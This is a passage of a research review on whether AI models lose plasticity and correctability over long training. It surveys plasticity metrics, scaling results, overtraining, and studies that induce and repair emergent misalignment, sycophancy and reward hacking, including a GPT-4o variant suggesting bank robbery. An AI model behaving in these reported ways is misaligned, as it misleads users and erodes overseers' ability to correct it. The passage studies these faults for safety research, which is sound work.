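| Smallest weight norm | 0.1968 |

The differences are small, but picking a checkpoint by dormancy or weight norm did slightly worse than picking the one that currently performed best. The brief trial, which retrained only the network's last layer, beat every metric.

### Gradient noise and unstable curvature

Readiness is measured before training starts. Baveja and colleagues instead monitor training itself for steps that are too large for the conditions.

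One limit on the step size comes from gradient noise and follows from the same algebra as readiness. The expected loss is sure to fall only if the step size is below 2R ÷ β, which is 1 in the one-weight example. With a step size of exactly 1, w either moves from 4 to 0 or stays at 4, and the loss is 4 in both cases. Larger batches raise the limit by averaging out the noise. With four examples per batch, R rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the limit rises to 1.6.

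When noise is much larger than the gradient g, R is close to B‖g‖²/σ², where B is the batch size and σ² is the variance of the gradient across single examples. Baveja and colleagues track this quantity and treat a step larger than it as dominated by noise. The quantity leaves out β, so a single step larger than it does not prove that the loss will rise.

The other limit comes from changes in sharpness. A steady sharpness of 10 allows any step size below 0.2, but if sharpness fluctuates, a step size that is safe at the mean sharpness will sometimes be too large. Baveja and colleagues show that the chance of a step being too large stays below 10% if the step size is at most 2 ÷ (mean + 3 × standard deviation). With a mean of 10, that limit is about 0.15 for a standard deviation of 1 and 0.05 for a standard deviation of 10.

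In practice they use a simpler, cruder rule, which makes the limit inversely proportional to curvature volatility. Curvature volatility is the squared deviation of sharpness from its recent average, divided by that average. Between the same two cases, this rule would tighten the limit a hundredfold instead of threefold.

The researchers tested both limits on the same 40 random-label digit tasks that had produced their counterexamples to the older metrics. The network had two layers of 256 units and made 250 passes through each task's images, in batches of 256. They had tuned its settings on a single task, as a developer who didn't know the later tasks would have to do. Under weight decay, curvature volatility rose before accuracy collapsed and then mirrored the collapse.

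A warning would have to follow that order, but the result comes from three runs of one small network, and the researchers did not set an alarm level beforehand or report how far in advance it would have been reached. They also combined the two limits into a predicted accuracy curve, based on the share of steps in which any layer exceeded its limit. This curve predicted drops in accuracy better than either limit alone. However, they rescaled it to fit the range of observed accuracies, so it predicts when accuracy will fall but not how far.

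An intervention strengthens the evidence for these signals. When the researchers automatically reduced the step size of any layer that exceeded the combined limit, the network with weight decay kept improving, whereas under ordinary training it fell to the level of guessing. The network could therefore still learn, and a developer in this position might be able to make a correction work with smaller steps or larger batches. The problem was mostly in the first layer. Figures for the whole network largely followed that layer and hid that deeper layers were stable, so a monitor would have to report on each layer separately.

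### From a ranking to an alarm

A metric can rank two checkpoints correctly without showing whether either can learn well enough. If readiness fell from 0.5 to 0.3 between two versions of Composer, Cursor's engineers would know that the newer one was probably less trainable, but not whether a correction would now take twice as long or fail. How much a change in the metric reflects a change in learning speed also depends on the training method. Doubling the weights of a normalised layer quarters its contribution to gradient strength. That matches the slowdown under plain gradient descent but overstates it under Adam.

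Prakash and colleagues come closer to providing an early warning, because their theory gives a condition that training must meet to succeed. In their simplified network, with a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, any component of the error with an eigenvalue below about 0.07 keeps at least half its size. If half the size of those components would still exceed the acceptable error, training will fail, and a developer could calculate this in advance. With 10,000 steps the cut-off drops to about 0.007, so the warning would apply to a particular correction and number of steps. Real networks would follow the theory only approximately.

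In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) predict the score a language model with 7 billion weights will get on a test of general knowledge after further training. They train the model for 100 steps on the proposed data and record features such as how fast the loss falls and how steady the gradients are. A predictor fitted to earlier runs then estimates the final score from these features and properties of the dataset. On 370 new runs, 95.1% of the estimates were within 3 percentage points of the actual score. A developer can therefore set a minimum predicted score for going ahead with training. But every run started from the same model, with different data and settings. Using this approach to detect declining correctability would require a similar record of corrections applied to checkpoints from many stages of a model's training.

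The evidence for readiness itself comes from much smaller networks. The digit classifier has about 100,000 weights, and the regression network has ten hidden units. All the tasks were supervised, with a fixed answer for each input. By contrast, Cursor fixed Composer's invalid commands by changing the reward, and in reinforcement learning the training data depend on what the model does. Before measuring readiness for such a change, engineers would have to run the model under the new reward and estimate the gradient from its behaviour.

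Computing readiness also requires labelled data from the future task, which for a correction means the corrective examples. Developers could prepare sets of examples for faults they can foresee, such as flattery or help with weapons, and compute readiness on each set before every release. That would not cover a fault like Composer's invalid commands, which its engineers discovered only after it had appeared.

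Once developers have the examples, they can also train a copy of the checkpoint on them. In the ranking test, the full readiness calculation used gradients from more than 10,000 examples, while a 100-step trial used 400. The smallest version of the calculation on digits used only 116, but it was less accurate. Readiness therefore saves computation only when a rough estimate is enough. Developers can also use a trial with actual corrective data to test whether the behaviour changes.

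## Evidence from language models

Most of the networks in these tests were image classifiers or game-playing agents, far smaller than deployed language models. Language models also differ in design and training. They are transformers with normalisation in every layer, and they learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in huge collections of text. Until recently, nobody had trained one on enough successive tasks of ordinary text to see whether it would lose plasticity. Researchers at Zyphra, an AI company in San Francisco, did so in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (June 2026).

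### Eight languages and a Vietnamese probe

Zyphra's researchers trained eight transformers on a sequence of tasks, each with 5 billion tokens of web text in a single language. The order was English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then the cycle repeated with newly sampled text. Runs lasted up to 48 cycles. The models ranged from 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. Parameters are a network's adjustable numbers, nearly all of them weights.

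After each cycle, the researchers copied the model and trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which is not closely related to any of the eight languages. They then threw the copy away, so the main model never learned any Vietnamese. During the probe they measured the loss on unseen Vietnamese text every 95 steps and took the area under the resulting curve. A smaller area means that the loss was lower over the course of the probe. They reported the change since the first cycle:

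change after cycle k = 100 × (area after cycle k ÷ area after cycle 1 − 1)

If the area were 3.00 after the first cycle and 2.97 after the tenth, the change would be −1%, an improvement.

The probe task was the same every time, so later probes were no harder than earlier ones. The researchers also cleared Adam's record of recent gradients before each task, so any decline had to come from the weights. One weakness is that the area depends on the loss at the start of the probe as well as on how fast the loss falls. A model that already predicts Vietnamese slightly better gets a smaller area even if it learns no faster.

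Training on other languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn, an effect called transfer. With more cycles, the benefit stopped growing, and the area eventually began to rise in all eight models. The 5-million and 12-million-parameter models got worse straight after the first cycle, while the 83-million model improved until the seventh. Larger models also improved more before getting worse. The area fell by at most 0.5% for the 53-million model and by more than 1.5% for the 314-million one.

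These changes are small. A 12-million-parameter model trained only on Japanese had an area about 2% larger than one trained only on English, so the choice of language affected the area more than several cycles of lost plasticity did. The models still learned Vietnamese, though more slowly, and none came close to collapsing like the digit network that Liu and Mou trained on random labels.

### How the onset depends on size

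To date the onset more exactly, the researchers added probes within each cycle, after Chinese and German as well as Russian, because these three languages help with Vietnamese to a similar degree. They smoothed the results over three probes at a time and took the lowest point of the curve as the onset. They then fitted a power law, where T is the number of the task at onset and P is the number of parameters:

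T = 0.000013 × P^0.8269

| Parameters | Observed onset (task) | Onset under the fitted law |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6 | 4 |
| 12 million | 6 | 9 |
| 27 million | 16 | 19 |
| 39 million | 18 | 25 |
| 53 million | 54 | 32 |
| 83 million | 54 | 46 |
| 106 million | 62 | 56 |
| 314 million | 118 | 138 |

For a model with one billion parameters, P^0.8269 is about 27.7 million, and multiplying by 0.000013 gives about 360 tasks, or 1.8 trillion tokens at 5 billion tokens per task. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling a model's size raises the number of tasks before onset by only about 77%. Zyphra's researchers conclude that making a model larger postpones the problem, with diminishing returns, but does not prevent it.

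The billion-parameter figure is extrapolated from only eight points to a model three times as large as any tested. Even if the power law is correct, the scatter of those points gives a 95% prediction interval of roughly 110 to 1,200 tasks, or about 0.5 to 6 trillion tokens. The evidence for diminishing returns is also weak. The standard error of the exponent is 0.10, so an exponent of 1, under which doubling the size would double the onset, is only 1.7 standard errors away from the estimate. The larger models also trained with lower learning rates, from 0.003 for the smallest model down to 0.001 for the largest. Dohare and colleagues had found that smaller steps delay the decline in image networks, so size may not account for all of the delay.

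The researchers also trained the 5-, 12- and 27-million-parameter models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and all three eventually lost plasticity. The largest took 475 billion tokens to become worse at the probe than when it was first measured, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. These figures are not quite comparable, because the first measurement came after 5 billion tokens in one case and 40 billion in the other. The models declined even though the data mixture never changed, which qualifies Liu and Mou's finding that gradual change largely prevents the loss. Smoother data may still delay it. However, the models were tiny, and 475 billion tokens is about 17,000 per parameter, far more than developers normally use.

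### Readings that did not follow the decline

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* compares the probe results with three internal measurements for the models with 12, 53 and 106 million parameters. Two of the measurements, average weight size and the share of dormant units, are familiar from smaller networks. The third is attention entropy. Attention is the part of a transformer that determines how much each earlier token influences the current one. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head assigns every available token a share pᵢ of its attention. The entropy of these shares, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, is zero if all the attention goes to one token and highest if every token gets the same share.

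The researchers called a head "collapsed" if its average entropy was below a tenth of the maximum, which is about the entropy of an even split between two tokens. They called it "lazy" if its entropy was above nine tenths of the maximum, which is about the entropy of an even split among 500 tokens. A lazy head mostly averages the text, so it provides little information about any particular word.

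None of the measurements matched the onset in all three models:

- **Weight size.** In the 53-million model, it rose steadily over the first seven cycles, while the probe results were still improving. In the 106-million model, the decline began at the eighth cycle, and weight size then fell steadily until the twentieth.
- **Dormant units.** Their share rose in the two larger models. In the 12-million model, which lost the most plasticity of the three, it did not rise after the fifth cycle, although learning kept getting worse.
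- **Attention entropy.** Collapsed heads became more common in the 53-million model and less common in the 106-million one. Lazy heads increased before the onset in the 106-million model but after it in the 12-million model.

An alarm based on weight size would therefore have gone off too early in one model and suggested a recovery in another. The rise in lazy heads came early enough to be a warning in the 106-million model, but only for someone who already knew it was the right sign for that model.

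Some of the damage was concentrated in single layers. More than 95% of the units in the eighth layer of the 53-million model became dormant, as did nearly 80% of those in the tenth layer of the 106-million model. However, the researchers measured dormancy on Vietnamese text, so some of these units may have specialised in other languages. The models also used the GeLU activation function, a smooth relative of ReLU, so a dormant unit produced little output but was not necessarily dead.

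The researchers say they have not found a "smoking gun". They did not report Hessian rank, sharpness or optimization readiness, which take the new task's labels into account and did better in some of the smaller networks. It is unknown whether those measures would have tracked the decline in these models.

### Longer pretraining and more fragile models

Language models normally go through pretraining, a long first stage on general text, before developers fine-tune them on smaller, more specific datasets. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) asked in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* whether a model can have too much pretraining. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, on Anthropic-HH, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that gave the best instruction-following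 results.

Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always gave a better model. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also did about 2% worse on general reasoning tests, roughly matching the checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not see it in models with 7 billion parameters, which they tested at up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

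Zyphra's researchers point out that both results fit their law, which predicts the onset at 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. The agreement is suggestive, but the prediction interval is so wide that the results were unlikely to fall outside it. The two studies also measured different things. The Vietnamese probe measures only how well a model learns something new, whereas much of the damage in OLMo-1B was to abilities it already had.

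Springer and colleagues attribute the damage to "progressive sensitivity", meaning that a weight change of a given size harms a model more the longer it has trained. To test this, they pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more harm to models with more pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

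They also show how this can happen in a network simple enough to analyse. It has two layers and no activation function, and it learns the features of its task one at a time, starting with the strongest. Suppose a feature has strength σ, the network has d inputs and d outputs, and γ is the size of the noise. Learning the feature then changes the loss of the noisy network by

2dγ²σ − σ²

The first term is the extra loss that noise causes once the network has learned the feature, and the second is the reduction in loss from learning it. If 2dγ² is 2, learning a feature of strength 5 lowers the noisy network's loss by 15, but learning a feature of strength 1 raises it by 1. The network learns weaker features later, so past some point further training makes the noisy network worse, even though the network without noise keeps improving.

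The OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from one training run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had been trained at lower learning rates as well as on more tokens. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that the falling learning rate is the main cause of catastrophic overtraining. Training with a high learning rate cannot settle where the loss surface is very sharp. Developers usually lower the rate late in pretraining because this improves the model, but it also lets the weights move into sharper regions.

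Two of the models that Rofin and colleagues examined, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, kept their learning rate constant for most of pretraining. Sharpness, which the researchers estimated from how much random noise altered the models' predictions, stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. Fine-tuning SmolLM3-3B also began to cause much more forgetting at that point. The timing is good evidence of causation, though Rofin and colleagues accept that it is not proof. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) provides some further support. Models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters performed better after fine-tuning if their learning rate had been kept constant than if it had fallen, even in cases where they had performed worse before fine-tuning.

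A falling learning rate cannot explain the Zyphra results, because those models trained at a constant rate after a short warm-up in each task. This is one reason to think the two groups of studies found different problems.

### Easily disrupted or unable to move

A model that is easily disrupted can still learn. Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as having shifted towards plasticity, because they pick up new features and lose old ones more readily. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned their small models on six datasets, using the best learning rate for each. Heavy pretraining eventually made the new task harder to learn on only two of the datasets, but it increased the damage to the model's predictions of general text on four.

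Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give an approximate formula for that damage. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, and H is the Hessian of the original loss, then

rise in the original loss ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ = ½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in that direction)

In the earlier example with four weights, where the loss is 5a² + ½b² + ½c², moving a by 0.1 from its best value raises the loss by 0.05. Moving b by the same distance raises it by 0.005, and moving d does not change it. For a given distance, the increase in loss depends on the curvature in the direction that fine-tuning takes. Watts and colleagues found that this curvature increased as pretraining went on, although in heavily trained models the formula usually overestimated the damage.

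They then pretrained models with sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each gradient at a point slightly uphill from the current weights so that training favours flatter regions, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. When they fine-tuned a 60-million-parameter model on computer code, its loss on general text rose by 0.1 instead of 0.5, and it learned the code equally well. In OLMo-2-1B, using the method only for a late stage of pretraining reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics but did not help after fine-tuning on text about music. In the code experiment, the researchers reduced fragility without changing how well the model learned, so the two are not the same thing.

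During corrective training, a developer can track the loss on the corrective examples and the loss on behaviour that should not change. If the loss on the corrective examples barely falls, the model is not learning the correction. If it falls but the other loss rises, the correction is working but damaging something else, which might include other safety training.

The usual way to protect a fragile model from damage is to lower the learning rate, but Springer and colleagues found that a rate low enough to prevent the damage sometimes left the model worse at the new task. If a correction must not harm anything else, a fragile model could therefore be as hard to correct as one that has lost plasticity.

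### Weight decay in pretraining

Weight decay during pretraining also affects how well a language model adapts later. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models that differed only in weight decay, fine-tuned them all the same way and compared the results. The usual setting is 0.1, which removes 0.004% of each weight per step at the peak learning rate in their OLMo-2 runs. At that rate, a setting of 1.0 removes 0.04%.

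The models Han and colleagues studied had between half a billion and 4 billion parameters. The pretraining weight decay that gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks was 1.0 with 20 pretraining tokens per parameter, and 0.3 with 140. The loss at the end of pretraining would have been a poor guide to performance after fine-tuning. With 140 tokens per parameter, that loss was lowest at a weight decay of 0.1 (2.609, compared with 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0), yet both models with stronger decay did better after fine-tuning. The advantage of stronger decay in pretraining persisted when Han and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay used in fine-tuning.

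One of Han and colleagues' fine-tuning tasks was close to corrective training. They mixed between 300 and 2,000 examples of safe answers into 20,000 ordinary instructions, then scored the models' responses to 100 harmful prompts. They report that stronger decay in pretraining helped on this task too. However, the models had never had safety training before, and a first round may be easier than removing a habit that earlier training had rewarded.

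The internal readings complicate the idea that falling rank is a bad sign. Models trained with weight decay set to 1.0 adapted better, yet the matrices that determine where their attention goes had about half the usual rank. This is the rank of weights, so it doesn't directly contradict the results for feature rank, but an alarm triggered by any loss of rank would have flagged the wrong models. Stronger decay also made it easier for a simple linear classifier to read a text's topic or sentiment from the models' features. Han and colleagues offer both changes as possible explanations for the better adaptation, but say the evidence is only correlational.

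The researchers changed only the decay, so the benefit is well established for these models, but it is less clear that the benefit is greater plasticity. They judged the models by their final scores, and a model with better-organised features could score higher without its weights responding any better to training. The longest runs also used 210 billion tokens, well short of the 1.8 trillion at which a one-billion-parameter model would start declining according to the Zyphra law. Zyphra's models all used the standard decay setting of 0.1, so nobody yet knows whether stronger decay would have postponed their decline.

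### Overconfident models and reinforcement learning

Many developers fine-tune a model on worked examples and then improve it with reinforcement learning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *When RL Fails after SFT* that too much fine-tuning can spoil the reinforcement learning that follows. They fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 100,000 mathematics examples, and saved one checkpoint after 2 passes through the data and another after 32. They then gave both checkpoints the same reinforcement learning.

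| | After 2 passes | After 32 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the training examples | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Average entropy of the next-token predictions | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| Average test score before reinforcement learning | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| Average test score after reinforcement learning | 17.0 | 14.9 |

A developer choosing by current performance would have picked the checkpoint with 32 passes, which gained 4.9 points from reinforcement learning. Using entropy instead would have led them to the better starting point, which gained 7.9 points. Entropy is easy to measure because it requires only the model's predictions, but a comparison of two checkpoints cannot show what level of entropy should cause concern.

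Low entropy means that the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token at each step, so it gives much the same answer every time. This hinders the kind of reinforcement learning that Liu and colleagues used, in which the model answers each problem eight times and training reinforces the answers that scored better than the others. If a model gets a problem right only once in 100 attempts, about 92% of its groups of eight will contain no correct answer to reinforce. The same would apply to correcting an assistant that almost always flatters its users, because it would produce few frank answers that a new reward for frankness could reinforce.

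The gradients are harder to interpret. They were larger in the checkpoint with 32 passes, yet its weights moved less during reinforcement learning. This is possible because large gradients do not produce large steps under Adam, and steps in conflicting directions cancel out. A monitor that treated large gradients as a sign of healthy learning would have ranked the wrong checkpoint higher. Liu and colleagues infer from the gradients and from spikes in the weight changes that the extra passes had moved the model into a sharp region of the loss surface. They report no measurement of curvature, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

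The test was deliberately extreme, with 32 passes, a constant learning rate and no weight decay. A second experiment, with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, gave mixed results. After reinforcement learning on simulated customer service for a shop, the heavily fine-tuned version scored 70.3 on that task and the moderately fine-tuned version scored 78.3. On a similar airline task that was not part of the training, the heavily fine-tuned version scored higher, at 19.9 against 16.1. For EvoLM-4B, at least, the lost gains were restored by Rejuvenation, a remedy that moves the weights part of the way back towards the original model.

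Reinforcement learning can narrow what a model does. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) trained language models on mathematics problems and found that they became more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt. But after about 300 steps, the models could solve fewer problems within 256 attempts than before training. Each update also had a growing effect on problems outside the batch, and reduced the probability of correct solutions that the original model had found. Nguyen and colleagues did not go on to train the models on something new, so they did not test plasticity. Their result still suggests a risk for a system such as Composer, which learns from rewards continually. If its engineers changed the reward after a long period of training, the model might produce few examples of the desired behaviour to reinforce, and the engineers would have to supply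 some themselves.

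## Experiments that apply corrective training

Correcting a language model means replacing something it already does, whereas teaching it Vietnamese or mathematics adds to what it can do. Some researchers have therefore deliberately given models a fault and tried to train it away. These experiments come closer to measuring correctability, but nearly all apply the correction soon after the fault appears rather than after a long period of continual learning.

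### Causing and repairing emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a fault in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. A group led by Jan Betley discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

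The OpenAI researchers then tried to repair a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They mainly measured the percentage of its answers to 44 prompts that were malicious or unethical. Training on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, reduced this to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. The same number of steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, even though the original fine-tuning had nothing to do with health.

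Both repairs looked complete on the main measure, but other measures improved more slowly. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour were still above their normal level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also kept writing insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. The researchers suggest that unrelated good data may mainly stop the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects, while secure code does more to reverse the original training.

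The same study used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a layer's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to GPT-4o's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. During the repair with health advice, the feature became less active but did not return to its original level.

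The feature's activity separated all the misaligned models in the main comparison from the aligned ones. It also rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the main measure was still zero. This is an early warning of a fault, but not of a loss of correctability. The researchers did not test whether the feature predicts correctability, which would have required repairing many misaligned checkpoints in the same way and checking whether those with a more active feature took longer. They also did not test whether the activity left after the health repair made a relapse more likely.

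### What the corrective data contain

Training on correct health advice or secure code could affect a model because the data is good or simply because it is more data. To separate these effects, *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared different kinds of training on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The original training mixture contained about 6,850 examples each of bad medical advice and ordinary chat. After training on this mixture, 28.5% of the model's coherent answers to a set of general questions were misaligned.

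Before training in the first experiment, Epifano either deleted some of the bad answers from the mixture or replaced them with correct answers to the same questions. The table gives the resulting rates of misaligned answers.

| Share of bad answers changed | Deleted | Replaced with correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

This comparison puts deletion at some disadvantage. Every run had the same number of steps, so runs with fewer examples repeated some of them, and deleting half the bad answers reduced the model's exposure to bad advice by only a third. But replacing a quarter of the bad answers reduced exposure by only a quarter and still worked much better, so the correct content seems to matter. When Epifano had 10% of the bad answers reworded with their mistakes left in, the rate of misaligned answers was 29.6%, no better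 than before.

The second experiment is closer to corrective training because it began with models that were already misaligned. Epifano trained each of them for another 107 steps on 1,712 examples. Training on corrections of the original bad answers reduced the misalignment rate to 2.4%, and training on correct answers to other medical questions reduced it to 2.5%. Training on ordinary chat reduced it only to 14.9%. The chat answers were about as long as the corrections, so answer length is unlikely to explain the difference.

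All three repairs started from the same checkpoints and took the same number of steps, so a metric computed without the corrective data, such as a count of dormant units, could not have predicted which repair would work best.

Correct answers to other questions worked as well as corrections of the original mistakes, which is encouraging because developers rarely know exactly which examples caused a fault. But the repaired models' medical advice still scored 10 to 13 points below the original model's on a 100-point scale. Epifano did not test whether the repair would survive further training. He cites evidence that harmless fine-tuning can remove misalignment on standard questions but leave it in place for prompts that resemble the original bad data.

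### Alternating good and bad advice

If corrective training only hides a fault, the fault might return quickly. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Emergent Mirage* by alternating training on good and bad financial advice. They again trained Qwen2.5-14B, using 6,000 questions that each had a safe answer and a risky one. Some runs went from bad advice to good and back to bad, while others started and ended with good advice. At intervals, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another model judge them.

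The researchers conclude that the apparent rapid realignment largely disappears once answer length is controlled. In the first runs, the rate of misaligned answers dropped within 40 examples of good advice and stayed low even when the bad advice returned, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, a second round of bad advice could make the repaired model misaligned again. They do not report how many examples the repair took in the matched runs.

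Epifano's result is less open to this objection. His corrections had to stay within 25% of the length of the bad answers they replaced, and they still removed most of the misalignment. He also used 1,712 examples instead of 40. Together, the two studies suggest that a short round of training can repair this fault, but that estimates based on a few dozen examples are unreliable.

Rao and colleagues also tracked two internal measurements. The first, the size of the gradient, was smaller during training on good advice. The second compared the direction of the weight changes over the previous five steps with the direction over the next five, to detect sharp turns, which earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment. They found a turn at around step 200 of the first phase, but the model's answers did not change at that point. In later phases the direction fluctuated whether the model was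 getting better or worse. Neither measurement reliably matched the model's behaviour at the time, and the researchers did not test whether either could be used to predict its response to the next round of training.

These runs provide little evidence about long continual learning. Each phase lasted about 700 steps, and the model's original weights, which make up nearly all of the network, stayed frozen through the end of the third phase. Only an adapter, a small set of added weights, could change, so any loss of plasticity must have come from the adapter. The simplest adapter, which Epifano also used, can shift the output of one layer in only one direction.

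### Elasticity

A repair may also fade because later training pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity. They divide it into resistance, which makes a pretrained model's original behaviour hard to change, and rebound, which makes that behaviour return quickly after it has changed.

To test for resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models in three stages and saved a checkpoint after each. They then trained later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones (backward) and earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones (forward). The training loss was lower for backward training in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. They conclude that undoing fine-tuning is easier than continuing it. But the loss also depends on how predictable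 the answers are. If earlier checkpoints gave more predictable answers, the backward loss would be lower even if the models were no easier to move in that direction. The share of the loss that training removed would have been a better measure.

The test for rebound is more convincing. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe examples. Models with more safe training were safer at first, but they deteriorated faster and ended up less safe than the others. The same happened when they trained models to write positive film reviews and then negative ones. In both tasks the decline was steep at first and then slowed. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the model approaching its pretrained behaviour and then resisting further change.

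Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data, since predicting text well and compressing it well are mathematically equivalent. If a small amount of new data disturbs the model, then for each older dataset

(size of the dataset) × (change in how well the model fits it) ≈ constant

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. If the pretraining data were a thousand times larger than the safety data, a small disturbance would damage the model's fit to the safety data about a thousand times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The derivation assumes that the model learns all the datasets together, so it ignores the order of training. In practice, safety training comes after pretraining, and order has a large effect on forgetting.

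Ji and colleagues found that rebound was stronger in larger models among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It was also stronger in checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, pretrained on 3 trillion tokens than in those pretrained on 2 trillion. This fits Springer and colleagues' finding that longer pretraining makes models easier to disrupt. Ji and colleagues did not measure dormant units, rank or curvature, so it is unknown whether any of these would have predicted which models rebounded most.

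Elasticity could also mean that the quick repairs of emergent misalignment make other corrections look easier than they are. GPT-4o behaved well before it was trained on insecure code, so the repair only had to restore its earlier behaviour. If restoring earlier behaviour is easier than teaching new behaviour, it might take much more training to teach a model a rule it has never followed, or to remove a habit it acquired in pretraining.

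### Further training that strengthens a fault

Some further training makes a fault worse even though it isn't meant to be harmful. Consistency training rewards a model for agreeing with itself, for example by giving similar answers to different wordings of a question. It appeals to developers because the model generates its own training targets, so people do not have to write them. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tested seven such methods on 108 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers had introduced a fault into each model.

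The effect depended on the fault. Methods in which models generate their own training answers reduced emergent misalignment in 72% of runs, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) in 63%, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) in only 25%. Another method, which trains a model to have the same internal activity whether or not a prompt contains a misleading cue, reduced reward hacking by an average of 55 percentage points but increased sycophancy by 19.

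Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy is a stable habit, so the model's own answers reinforce it, while reward hacking takes many forms and tends to disappear when the model has to be consistent. In support of this, they found that smaller and larger models' answers to the same prompts differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This comparison could become a useful predictor, but so far it covers only two faults, and they made it to explain results they already had.

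Africa and Mani also tried to predict the effect of generating several answers and training on the one with the highest score. Suppose a model flatters the user in 60% of its answers and flattering answers always score higher than frank ones. The best of three answers will be frank only if all three are, which happens 6.4% of the time, so 93.6% of the training examples will be flattering. If the scores are unrelated to flattery, the figure stays at 60%. They prove that, in general, choosing by score strengthens a fault if higher-scoring answers are more likely to contain it, and weakens it if they are less likely to.

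The scores were mostly unrelated to the faults, yet training changed behaviour substantially. Training a model on its own most likely answers, with no selection, reduced reward hacking by about 7 points on average and left sycophancy almost unchanged. The selection rule therefore predicted the overall effect poorly, although the researchers think that selecting or refining answers contributed to the rise in sycophancy.

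"Entrench" suggests that the fault also became harder to remove, but the researchers did not test this. They only measured how often each fault appeared before and after consistency training. The fault could plausibly be harder to remove with reinforcement learning, which needs some frank answers to reward, but training on worked examples might avoid that problem. The increase in sycophancy was concentrated in base models, which have had no instruction training. In a comparison using Llama 3.1, the increase averaged about 20 points in the base versions and almost nothing in the instruction-tuned ones.

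### The same correction after more training

To find out whether long training makes a model harder to correct, researchers need to apply the same correction to checkpoints with different amounts of earlier training. Wang, Dorchen and Jin did this on a very small scale in their paper on teachability, the capacity to keep learning from human correction. They trained a simple learner on an artificial classification task. One version stopped at a fixed limit on the total size of its training steps, a second went slightly past the limit, and a third went to 2.4 times the limit. All three then received the same limited correction, and the researchers measured how much each improved on held-out examples.

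| | At the limit | Slightly past it | 2.4 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the correction | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0047 ± 0.0038 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |
| Gain per unit of weight change | 0.0796 ± 0.0520 | 0.0748 ± 0.0505 | 0.0610 ± 0.0390 |

The gain fell by 0.0006, or about 12%, while accuracy on the original task barely changed, from 91.7% for the first version to 91.5% for the last. But the fall in the gain is much smaller than the spread of either result. If the spreads are standard deviations across independent runs, detecting a difference this small reliably would take more than 500 runs of each version. Half the fall also came in the first 5% of the extra training, which is hard to explain as gradual deterioration. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that correctability declines, though it illustrates how a decline could go unnoticed.

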